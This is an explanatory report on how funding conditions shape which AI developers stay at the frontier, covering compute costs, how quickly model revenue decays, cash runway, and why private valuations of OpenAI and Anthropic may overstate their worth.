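# How funding conditions shape which AI developers remain at the frontier

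## What it costs to stay at the frontier

The frontier of artificial intelligence consists of the most capable general-purpose AI models at any time and the developers that make them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and analysing images. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. The computing power, or compute, needed to train and run them costs each leading developer billions of dollars a year. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent far more than they earned in 2025 and covered the difference with investors' money. A developer's place at the frontier therefore depends partly on funding conditions, meaning how much money developers can raise at a given time, from whom and on what terms.

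The industry does not expect the cost of staying at the frontier to fall. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes developers as betting that computing power will remain important, and cites the hundreds of billions of dollars of data centre investment they have announced.

### Who belongs to it

There is no official list of frontier developers, and any list depends on its cutoff and date. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, offer a workable rule. They rank all the model versions available in a given week by a composite of test scores, and count a new version as frontier if it enters in the top tenth. About eleven versions a year qualify. A frontier version keeps the same abilities for as long as anyone runs it, but newer versions push it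 down the ranking.

Any reasonable list of frontier developers in late 2026 includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok models, compete from a weaker position. The order at the top changes quickly. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that the lead could be fleeting, since Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. By October, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others over the summer.

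Whether developers further back count as being at the frontier depends on how strictly the frontier is defined. Some developers, such as China's DeepSeek, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between the best open-weight model and the frontier roughly halved between early 2024 and May 2026, to 0.39 standard deviations of capability. The frontier advances by about one standard deviation a year, so the remaining gap amounts to four or five months.

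### Where the money goes

A frontier developer has four main costs: the final training run, experiments, inference and staff. The final training run is the long computation that produces the model it releases. Experiments are the rest of its research computing, including small tests of new methods and runs that researchers abandon. Final runs and experiments together make up R&D compute. Inference means running the finished model to answer customers' requests.

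Final training runs account for a small part of what developers spend on research compute. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a frontier run costs between $100 million and $1 billion. They also compared the estimated cost of the final runs behind the model versions that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2025 with each company's spending on research compute that year, which was $8.3 billion at OpenAI and $4.1 billion at Anthropic. At each company, research compute cost more than ten times as much as the final runs, which implies that the final runs cost less than $830 million in total at OpenAI and less than $410 million at Anthropic.

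The comparison is rough because most of the run costs are low-confidence estimates and some 2025 research compute presumably went into models released in 2026. Even if the final runs had cost twice the estimate, they would have accounted for no more than a fifth of research compute. The ratio also suggests why following the frontier is cheaper than advancing it. A developer that already knows which methods work can skip many of the experiments used to find them.

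The best comparison of whole budgets comes from Epoch AI, a research group that broke down spending at Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies listed on the stock market in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
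| Serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (in the line above) | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

R&D compute is the largest identifiable expense at all three developers. The cost of serving customers depends on how many there are, and Z.ai had few in early 2025.

Epoch AI had to rely on press reports to estimate Anthropic's costs, and the company's own accounts have since shown higher costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reports revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, which implies operating costs of about $12.7 billion. Compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion. That leaves about $5.3 billion for staff and everything else, well above the estimated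 $2.9 billion.

OpenAI is larger, with costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's compute and owns part of the company. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of serving OpenAI's users at $8.0 billion, including $3.5 billion for users who paid nothing.

These costs can rise quickly, as they later did at Anthropic. On October 26, 2026, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported from the filing that compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. The research firm Sacra put the cost for the third quarter alone at $9.863 billion, more than in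 the whole of 2025.

Revenue grew even faster for most of this period. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The figure then rose to about 58 cents in the third quarter, which Anthropic blamed on $5 billion of short-term compute bought at higher prices. These ratios don't show whether revenue from serving customers covers its cost, because the compute figures combine research with serving.

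### Why the spending has to be repeated

Unlike a factory, which earns money as it slowly wears out, a trained model does not wear out. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same, so it answers a question the same way years later. But its earnings can collapse, because customers compare it with the other models on sale.

Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly this happens using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every developer. Buyers there can switch models by changing one line of text, and they pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. The economists calculated each version's share of the platform's paid revenue for every week from February 2024 to October 2026, estimating its revenue by multiplying tokens by list prices. They followed 62 frontier versions for up to a year, starting around each version's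 fifth week, once buyers had had time to adopt it.

The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. After a year it had about 4 percent of that share left. Other measures of the decline give yearly losses between 91 and 97 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed this pattern. It climbed to 18 percent of the platform's paid revenue, fell in steps as rivals released new models, and held under 1 percent a year after its launch.

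Newer versions from rival developers accounted for about four fifths of the lost share. A developer's own newer versions accounted for between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily its customers move from one of its models to the next, and price cuts accounted for almost none. As a baseline for these estimates, Zhang and colleagues assume that versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices have constant appeal, so any fall in their combined share reflects the appeal of other products. When they moved the cut-off anywhere between 12 and 45 weeks, the portion attributed to rivals stayed between 76 and 90 percent. At 52 weeks it dropped to 53 percent, but few versions are old enough to form a baseline at that cut-off.

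Their model of demand gives the speed of the loss a simple form. If rivals keep pace with the frontier and prices hold steady, a product that stands still loses share at the yearly rate

rate of loss = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability (estimated at 2.74), s is the product's market share, and g is the yearly growth of capability at the frontier (estimated at 1.03). A typical frontier version, with 1.6 percent of the market, loses share at a logarithmic rate of 2.78 a year, or about 94 percent in a year. This is close to the loss measured directly in the marketplace data. The same formula applies to a whole company. If a leading developer with 27 percent of the market stopped releasing models, it would lose share at a rate of 2.07 and have roughly an eighth of its original share left after a year.

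These are losses of share, and a small share of a fast-growing market can still bring in substantial revenue. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than at the start. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the big developers. If its revenue had grown only as fast as theirs, the median version's earnings would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

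Its customers can also leave unusually easily. Large companies that have tested a model and built it into their systems switch more slowly. The rate also differs by kind of work. A frontier version's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, while in translation it shows no measurable decline. The 96 percent figure is best read as the rate for business that rivals can easily win.

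Anthropic's accounts, which include those large customers, support the same conclusion. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue comes from models six months old or less. Much of that revenue must come from customers moving from one Claude model to the next, so the figure is only weak evidence of losses to rivals, but it does show how much Anthropic's income depends on its latest releases.

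Because a version earns money for only a short time, it must sell quickly to recover its development cost. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, if 60 percent of revenue is left after the cost of serving customers, a version must reach yearly revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within about a month of launch to earn that cost back. A $1 billion training run would need sales running at close to $3 billion a year almost at once. For the ten versions with an estimate of the final run's cost, the median earned 2.6 times that cost over its lifetime. But final runs were less than a tenth of research compute at both companies, so this multiple doesn't show that versions recovered their full development cost.

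Continued investment is rational because data, methods and infrastructure carry over into the next model and lose value more slowly than any single version. A developer's lead from one release shrinks to about two thirds of its size after six months and two fifths after a year, although the estimate has a wide margin of error. The economists conclude that at least three quarters of a year's spending on the versions themselves only replaces capability that competitors have made obsolete.

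### The kinds of money that pay for it

The simplest source of funding is revenue from customers. A developer whose revenue does not cover its costs can raise equity by selling new shares in the company. It never has to pay this money back, but the existing owners then own a smaller part of the business.

A company and its investors set the price of new shares by agreeing on a valuation. The pre-money valuation is what they agree the company is worth before the investment, and the post-money valuation adds the new cash. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Its pre-money valuation was therefore $900 billion, and investors in the round bought about 6.7 percent of the company.

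Debt, by contrast, gives the lender no share of the company's growth, but the company must pay interest and repay the loan on fixed dates, whether or not business is good. A convertible note starts as a loan and can later turn into shares on terms agreed in advance. A developer owned by a larger, profitable company can also use its parent's profits, without having to persuade outside investors each time it wants to spend them.

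Convertible notes can make a company's accounts look alarming. When the company's valuation rises, so does the value of the shares noteholders will receive, and the company has to book that increase as a loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from this charge. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the same six months.

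Most of Anthropic's $42 billion loss in 2025 was also not cash spent. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) attributes $34 billion of it to an accounting charge. Nolan had described Anthropic as burning $42 billion in cash, which overstated the amount that left the company's bank account.

### Cash, burn and runway

A company fails when it cannot pay its bills, so cash matters more here than accounting profit. Over a year, a developer's cash changes as follows:

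cash next year = cash this year + revenue + new funding − operating costs − compute

Operating costs here are staff and all other costs except compute, and each term counts only cash paid or received. Burn is operating costs plus compute, minus revenue. Runway is how long a company's cash will last at its present burn without new funding, which equals its cash divided by its burn.

Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 nearly fit this identity. The company began the year with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the leaked accounts that Nolan described. Parekh reports $110.8 billion of new financing and $3.9 billion from operations, which would bring the total to about $135 billion. The balance at the end of June was $131.7 billion. The $3.3 billion difference probably went to equipment and longer-term investments, which operating cash flow leaves out.

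Mowshowitz concludes from the same accounts that Anthropic had spent very little money, since it had raised about $141 billion since its founding and still held about $131 billion. That is true of investors' money, most of which had arrived only in the preceding six months. The company's total spending was many times higher, but customers had covered most of it.

Suppose a growing developer has $14 billion in cash. Each month it earns $1 billion, pays $0.5 billion in operating costs and buys $1.5 billion of compute, so it burns $1 billion a month and has 14 months of runway. If nothing changes and it raises no money, the identity for the year gives 14 + 12 + 0 − 6 − 18 = 2, so it ends the year with $2 billion, enough for two more months.

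If revenue and both kinds of cost grow by 5 percent a month, the company's burn does too, and the cash runs out after about 11 months instead of 14, even though the company looks healthier every month. If revenue grows at that pace while costs stay flat, the company breaks even in its fifteenth or sixteenth month with about $5.6 billion left and never needs another investor.

That second path is difficult for a frontier developer because it requires holding compute flat, and multi-year contracts may already have committed the developer to buying more. If it does hold compute flat while its rivals buy more, its models are likely to fall behind and lose customers at roughly the rates seen on OpenRouter. The 5 percent growth in revenue would then probably stop well before the fifteenth month.

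## How a private valuation is set, and why it can overstate a company's worth

Until Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it and OpenAI both sold shares only in private funding rounds, to investors they had chosen. After each round, the press reported a valuation for the whole company. A higher valuation lets the company raise the same money by selling a smaller stake. But nobody has paid or offered that amount for the whole company. The investors bought a small part of it, often on better terms than the other owners have.

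### From one price to a headline

The company and its lead investors negotiate a price per share, and the other investors in the round buy at that price. The post-money valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. The total normally includes employees' stock options, which are rights to buy shares later, and options the company has set aside but not yet given out.

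*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) uses the payments company Square as an example. In October 2014, Square raised $150 million by selling 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by the 388 million shares and options it then had gave a post-money valuation of $6 billion. The valuation applied the price of the new shares, which were 2.5 percent of the total, to all the others.

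OpenAI and Anthropic have sold larger stakes than that, but still small ones. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, collected the figures the two companies announced. Dividing the new money by the valuation gives the stake sold, if all the money arrives.

| Round | New money | Post-money valuation | Stake sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
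| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |

A listed company's market value is also its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and only a small fraction of those shares change hands on a given day. But owners who think the price is too high can sell, and outsiders can bet against it, so pessimists help set the price. In a private round, pessimists can only stay out, so the investors willing to pay the most set the price. Most listed companies also have a single class of ordinary shares, so every share has the same price, while private companies usually create a new class each time they raise money.

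### Why the newest shares are worth more

Investors in private rounds usually buy preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack. The most common is a liquidation preference, which means that if the company is sold or shuts down, these investors get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. They will give up this right and take their percentage of the proceeds instead whenever that pays more.

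Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 10 percent of a company and has the right to get its money back first. The headline valuation is $10 billion. The company is equally likely to sell for $15 billion or $0.5 billion. If it sells for $15 billion, the investor takes 10 percent, or $1.5 billion. If it sells for $0.5 billion, the investor takes all of it and the other owners get nothing. The investor receives $1 billion on average, so it paid a fair price. But the company is worth only $7.75 billion on average, so the headline valuation is 29 percent too high.

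Without the preference, the investor would receive 10 percent in either case, an average of $775 million, and would pay no more than that. The headline valuation would then be $7.75 billion, which is the correct figure. The preference is therefore worth $225 million to this investor, but the usual calculation values every share as if it came with one. Ordinary shareholders are the most likely to be misled, because a 1 percent stake looks worth $100 million at the headline price, while each 1 percent they hold is worth $75 million.

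The size of the error depends on how likely failure is. If the bad case had a 10 percent chance, the investor would pay $1.4 billion for the same stake. The headline valuation would be $14 billion and the company would be worth $13.55 billion, an overstatement of about 3 percent. How investors get their money out also matters, because preferred shares usually turn into ordinary ones when a company lists. If the bad case were a listing at $0.5 billion, the preference would not protect the investor, whose shares would be worth $50 million.

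### How large the overstatement is

Gornall and Strebulaev estimated the error for real companies. They found 156 US companies founded after 1994 that had raised venture capital (investment in young private companies) at a valuation above $1 billion, and obtained the necessary legal documents for 135 of them. These were mainly certificates of incorporation, which set out what each class of share is entitled to. Lawyers and law students read the certificates and recorded the terms.

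The economists then worked backwards from the price of the newest shares. They assumed that the investors had paid a fair price and looked for the company value that would make it fair:

I = E[e^(−rT) × f(X)]

I is the amount invested, X is the company's value when investors cash out, T is the number of years until then, r is the interest rate, and f(X) is what the new investors receive under their contract at that value. E is the risk-adjusted average over possible outcomes. In a sale, the simplest preferred share pays the larger of the investor's percentage of X and the original investment, but never more than X. In the model, a company's value moves randomly with a yearly volatility of 90 percent, and investors cash out after four years on average.

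Gornall and Strebulaev found in a 2020 *Journal of Financial Economics* paper that post-money valuations averaged 48 percent above fair value. Of the 135 companies they studied, 14 had valuations more than double their estimated worth, and 65 fell below $1 billion when they priced each class of share separately. The 2017 working paper had put the average overvaluation at 50 percent and the median at 37 percent.

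Gornall and Strebulaev applied the terms one at a time to a hypothetical company that raises $100 million at a $1 billion valuation, to see which matter most. The table, based on the working paper, shows the results and the percentage of real companies whose newest investors had each kind of protection.

| Protection for the newest investors | Overstatement in the model company | Companies granting this kind of protection |
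|---|---|---|
| Money back first in a sale, ranking equally with earlier investors | 30% | Nearly all |
| Money back ahead of earlier investors too | 36% | 32% |
| Veto over a listing at less than half the price paid | 48% | 24% |
| Money back plus a share of what remains | 53% | 13% |
| Extra shares if a listing is below the price paid | 56% | 14% |
| Twice the money back in a sale | 94% | 6% (any multiple above one) |

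Ordinary investor protections produce much of the gap, although about 7 of the 30 points in the first row come from counting options that nobody holds yet. The largest errors come from guarantees that compensate investors for a disappointing stock market listing or promise them more than they invested. Square had guaranteed its newest investors a 20 percent return in any listing. When it listed in November 2015 at $9 a share, 42 percent below what they had paid, it had to give them $93 million of extra shares. The model estimated that Square was worth $2.2 billion after the 2014 round, and the listing valued it at $2.66 billion, not counting the new money it raised.

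A company can use such terms to report a rising valuation while its worth falls. SpaceX raised money in August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches. Its post-money valuation rose by 36 percent from the previous round, but it had promised the new investors that in a sale they would get twice their money back before anyone else was paid. According to the model, the company's fair value had fallen by 67 percent. Gornall and Strebulaev don't accuse SpaceX of manipulation, since it may have needed generous terms to raise money at all. Headline valuations are therefore least reliable when money is scarce, because a company that can't get the price it wants on ordinary terms can get it by offering investors protections.

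### How far to trust the estimate

The method measures the difference between classes of share, but it does not test whether the newest investors paid too much. If they did, the company is worth even less than the model's estimate, and if they paid too little, it is worth more.

The result also depends on investors keeping their protections until they need them. In a crisis, a company may persuade or force earlier investors to give up their rights to attract new money. When Gornall and Strebulaev assumed this happens a quarter of the time, the median overstatement fell from 37 to 28 percent. It fell to 27 percent if investors never block a listing that hurts them, and to 23 percent if the company always chooses between a sale and a listing to suit its ordinary shareholders. Some overstatement remained in every test, but Gornall and Strebulaev mostly changed one assumption at a time, and changing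 several together could shrink it further. Private side agreements, which they could not see, could increase it.

Later outcomes offer some evidence that struggling companies give the most generous terms, though the sample is small. Of the 135 companies, 44 had listed, found a buyer or closed by August 2017. Among these, the least successful fifth had valuations overstated by an average of 79 percent at their last round, compared with 43 percent for the most successful fifth.

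The 48 percent average overstatement is probably too high for OpenAI and Anthropic. Half of the companies in the sample had valuations of about $1.5 billion or less, and the largest ones had usually given investors fewer protections. Uber's headline valuation of $68 billion was 12 percent too high, and Airbnb's $30 billion was 15 percent too high. But a single clause giving Uber's newest investors a veto over any public listing below the price they paid would have raised the estimate for Uber from 12 to 52 percent. An outsider who doesn't know the terms cannot correct a headline valuation with any confidence.

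### What is public about OpenAI's March 2026 round

OpenAI (2026) reported closing its round on March 31 with $122 billion in "committed capital" and a new valuation of $852 billion. Investors had agreed in February on a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, so about a seventh of the new valuation is the money committed in the round.

Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. The remaining $12 billion came from other investors, including more than $3 billion from individuals who bought through banks.

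Several of the terms are public because Amazon and SoftBank, both listed companies, had to inform their own shareholders. SoftBank was buying preferred shares in three instalments of $10 billion, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), and these shares convert automatically into ordinary ones if OpenAI lists. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the date of its first payment of $15 billion and the conditions for the other $35 billion. Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but had to buy them if OpenAI listed in the United States or met certain milestones. That obligation would lapse at the end of 2028.

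GeekWire found that Amazon had blacked out the milestones in the published contract, along with the events that would cancel the commitment and the definition of a serious breach. The companies also kept their collaboration agreement private, although the $35 billion commitment would have ended if that agreement did.

The two disclosures also omit the liquidation preference on the new shares, which is the main term an outsider would need to apply Gornall and Strebulaev's method. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) specified one for OpenAI's previous round. Investors would get their money back with no multiple, and the shares would convert in a listing. If the 2026 shares have similar terms, OpenAI's case may resemble Uber's or Airbnb's. An overstatement of 12 to 15 percent would put the company's worth at roughly $740 to $760 billion.

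### Promised money and money counted twice

Committed capital can include money a company has not yet received. Of the $122 billion committed to OpenAI, $55 billion was Amazon's conditional $35 billion and SoftBank's two later instalments, so OpenAI can have received at most $67 billion when the round closed. For a company that spends cash quickly, this difference matters more than any error in the valuation. Had the $35 billion never arrived, the same share price would have given a valuation of $817 billion, only 4 percent lower, but OpenAI would have had 29 percent less money from the round.

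Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion of the conditional sum in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion by early August, although OpenAI had not listed. Amazon still did not name the milestones. SoftBank borrowed the money for its July instalment, as it disclosed in *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), and planned to pay the last one on October 1. By November it had invested about $65 billion in OpenAI in total, according to 金融界's *OpenAI下调IPO前融资目标 估值降至1.25万亿美元* (2026). That figure is consistent with SoftBank having paid all three instalments.

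SoftBank's 2025 investment carried a greater risk for OpenAI. SoftBank agreed to a second payment of up to $30 billion, but only $10 billion if OpenAI failed to reorganise its ownership structure in time. The round's headline figure of $40 billion therefore depended on the reorganisation succeeding.

Funding announcements can also overlap, so adding them together can count the same money twice. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its $65 billion round in May included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. OpenAI announced $110 billion for its round in February and $122 billion in March, and the second figure includes the first.

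Double counting exaggerates how much new money investors are willing to provide, although it does not change the price per share. The new commitments in Anthropic's round came to $50 billion, enough to buy about 5 percent of the company at the announced valuation.

### Investors with something to sell

A strategic investor also does business with the company it funds, and can profit from that business as well as from its shares. Peterson notes that the suppliers of computing services that invested in OpenAI and Anthropic may gain both from selling them those services and from owning their shares. Such an investor can rationally pay more for the shares than it thinks they are worth.

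Alongside its investment, Amazon signed a deal that expanded OpenAI's existing $38 billion cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years. Suppose, for illustration, that Amazon expected to make $10 billion in profit from the extra $100 billion and would not have won the business without investing. It could then have paid $50 billion for shares worth $40 billion and still broken even. If every investor in the round paid the same share price, the headline valuation would be 25 percent too high, before adjusting for preferred shares.

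Suppliers provided most of the money in OpenAI's $122 billion round. Amazon invested $50 billion and Nvidia invested $30 billion. IFR's *OpenAI secures US$110bn as Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank go all-in* (2026) describes Nvidia's investment as part of a commitment by OpenAI to buy more Nvidia chips. SoftBank, which is also OpenAI's partner in building data centres, invested $30 billion. Only about $12 billion came from everyone else, including Microsoft, another supplier.

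Still, the smaller investors included fund managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, which had no chips or cloud services to sell to OpenAI. Their participation is evidence that the price did not just reflect a hidden discount on compute, but they invested too little to show that OpenAI could have raised the whole $122 billion from investors like them.

Anthropic's May valuation is less open to this objection. Four investment firms, Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, led the round. The cloud companies' $15 billion made up 23 percent of the money. Three memory chip makers, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, also invested, but Anthropic did not disclose how much.

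### Prices that go out of date

A listed company's share price updates every few seconds while the market is open, but the press keeps quoting a private company's valuation until its next funding round. That valuation may already be out of date when the company announces it. OpenAI's investors had agreed on the $730 billion figure by February 27, more than a month before the round closed. Amazon's contract let it keep buying shares at the February price, so its summer payments don't show what OpenAI was worth by then.

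An old valuation of a fast-growing company is more likely to be too low. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion after its February 2026 round. Three months later its pre-money valuation was $900 billion, so anyone still using the February figure would have valued the company at well under half of what investors were about to pay. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company listed at $1.5 trillion in November.

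When a company's prospects worsen, its valuation can stay too high until its next funding round closes. OpenAI set out in September to raise money at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion, and by early November it had lowered the figure to $1.25 trillion. Until that round closed, the valuation from its last completed round was still $852 billion. Some investors revise their estimates between rounds. SoftBank, which owns about 13 percent of OpenAI, reassesses the value of its shares every quarter and reports the change as a profit or loss, but this is an owner's estimate, and no buyer has to agree with it.

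## What a valuation says about revenue and capability

A valuation, even one that share terms have not inflated, is a forecast of what a company will earn over many years. It is poor evidence of the company's current revenue or the capability of its models. People often assume that a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars must already have high revenue or an unusually capable model, and both are roughly true of OpenAI and Anthropic. But in the weeks around Anthropic's stock market listing, its valuation moved by hundreds of billions of dollars with little new information about its revenue or models.

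### Working back from the price

Analysts usually estimate a company's future revenue and work out from it what the company is worth. Peterson did the reverse, taking the valuations from OpenAI's March 2026 round and Anthropic's May 2026 round as given and solving for the yearly revenue that would justify them ten years later. The equation is

λP = Σ (t = 1 to T) [ R₀ × (R_T / R₀)^(t/T) × m_t / (1 + r)^t ] + q × R_T × m_T × (1 + g) / [ (r − g) × (1 + r)^T ]

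where m_t = m₀ + (m_T − m₀) × t / T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| P | Announced post-money valuation | $852 billion (OpenAI), $965 billion (Anthropic) |
| λ | Portion of that valuation the business has to justify | 1 |
| R₀ | Run rate at the start | $24 billion (OpenAI), $47 billion (Anthropic) |
| R_T | Yearly revenue in the final year, the unknown | Solved for |
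| T | Number of years | 10 |
| m_t | Cash margin in year t, meaning the share of revenue left after operating costs, taxes and investment | Rises in a straight line from −10% to 25% |
| r | Discount rate, the yearly return investors require | 15% |
| g | Yearly growth after the final year | 2% |
| q | Portion of the value after the final year that counts | 1 |

The first term on the right adds up the cash the company generates in each of the first ten years, and the second covers every year after that. Both terms reduce the value of distant cash, because investors want a return for waiting and for the risk that the money never comes. At a discount rate of 15 percent, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 25 cents today. Peterson took only the valuations and the starting run rates from company announcements and had to assume the rest.

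In the reference case, OpenAI would need revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten, which means average growth of 49 percent a year. Anthropic would need $1.47 trillion, or 41 percent a year. In a more favourable case, investors accept a return of 10 percent and the companies eventually keep 40 percent of revenue as cash. OpenAI would then need $347 billion, or growth of 31 percent a year, and Anthropic would need $386 billion, or 23 percent a year.

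| Change from the reference case | OpenAI, year-ten revenue | Anthropic, year-ten revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| Discount rate of 10% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| Final margin of 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| Both | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| Business justifies only 75% of the valuation | $982 billion | $1.09 trillion |
| Only half of the value after year ten counts | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion |

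The last row has such a large effect because most of the value comes after year ten, 75 percent for OpenAI and 74 percent for Anthropic. On the reference path, Anthropic has revenue of $186 billion in year four, but its 4 percent margin leaves $7.4 billion of cash, worth $4.3 billion today. The first ten years together contribute about $253 billion of its $965 billion valuation. In the favourable case, the years after year ten contribute about 80 percent of the value.

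Current revenue has very little effect on the revenue required in year ten. When Peterson doubled the starting run rates and changed nothing else, the required revenue fell by only 2 to 3 percent. Someone who knew Anthropic's valuation and all of Peterson's assumptions still could not tell whether the company was earning $47 billion a year or twice that.

Peterson considers the requirements demanding but possible to meet by selling access to models. In the reference case, the two companies together would need to earn $2.79 trillion, or 56 percent of a hypothetical $5 trillion world market for AI software and services in 2036. In the favourable case, they would need 15 percent of that market. The companies could also earn money from other sources, such as royalties on drugs that their models help to discover, but little of that income exists yet. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI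 expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in between 2026 and 2030. Losses on that scale in the first five years would raise OpenAI's requirement in the reference case to $1.63 trillion.

PitchBook (2026), a private-company research firm, also worked back from Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. It concluded that the price required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion as early as 2030, with 40 to 50 percent left after the direct cost of serving customers. That revenue is roughly twice what Peterson's reference path has Anthropic earning after four years. Since two careful analyses of the same price can differ by that much, we can't infer from the price alone what revenue investors expect.

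### Comparing valuations with run rates

A simpler check is to divide the valuation by the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. OpenAI reported revenue of about $2 billion a month in March, or $24 billion a year, so its valuation was 35.5 times its run rate. Anthropic's valuation was at most about 20.5 times its run rate. Peterson warns against concluding from these ratios that investors paid far more for each dollar of OpenAI's revenue.

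No auditor has checked either run rate, and companies calculate them differently. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that most companies scale up recent revenue, while some scale up recent bookings, which are orders that customers may not have paid for yet. Anthropic disclosed only that its run rate was above $47 billion, so the ratio is at most 20.5.

A developer's reported revenue also depends on how it records sales through cloud companies. When a customer buys $100 of access to a model through a cloud marketplace and the cloud company keeps $16, the developer can record either revenue of $100 and a cost of $16, or revenue of $84. Its cash is the same either way. Press reports suggest that AI companies use different methods. Anthropic used the first in 2025, when 47 percent of its revenue came through cloud marketplaces and their fees took about 16 percent of those sales. Under the second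 method, its revenue for the year would have been 7.6 percent lower. If the same proportion held in May 2026, its run rate would drop to about $43 billion and its ratio would rise to 22.

The choice of period matters far more than either of these. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and Anthropic had $4.6 billion. OpenAI's valuation was 65 times its 2025 revenue and Anthropic's was 210 times, so Anthropic, which looked cheaper on run rates, looks more than three times as expensive. Anthropic was growing so fast that its 2025 revenue was a poor guide to its revenue in May.

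Run rates are useful for following one company over time. Anthropic's was reasonably consistent with the accounts it published. The third-quarter figures that Parekh reports imply revenue of about $11.5 billion in the second quarter, or $46 billion a year. Anthropic's valuation rose with its run rate, but more slowly. It was up to 37 times the run rate in September 2025 and 27 times in February 2026. So a large rise in one company's valuation is some evidence that its revenue has risen. The level of a valuation is much weaker evidence of revenue, especially in comparisons between companies.

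### Why a higher valuation produced a larger loss

Anthropic's rising valuation also increased its reported losses, through its convertible notes. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and agrees that the lender can convert the loan into 100 million shares. Each share is worth $10 at signing, so the shares are worth as much as the loan. If the next funding round prices the shares at $30, the lender's claim is worth $3 billion and the company has to report a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid out no cash and its customers and costs haven't changed.

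If the price then falls to $20, the company reports a gain of $1 billion. A drop in investors' confidence would therefore improve its reported result. The charge reflects a real cost, but existing shareholders bear it, because they are handing over shares for less than those shares are now worth.

This kind of charge is the main reason Anthropic's operating loss of about $8 billion in 2025 became a net loss of about $42 billion, and the gap widened as the valuation climbed in 2026. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and attributes much of it to a one-off charge, although Anthropic had booked the same kind of charge in 2025. Such charges stop once the notes convert to shares. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show a similar pattern, with an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion.

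### Valuation and capability

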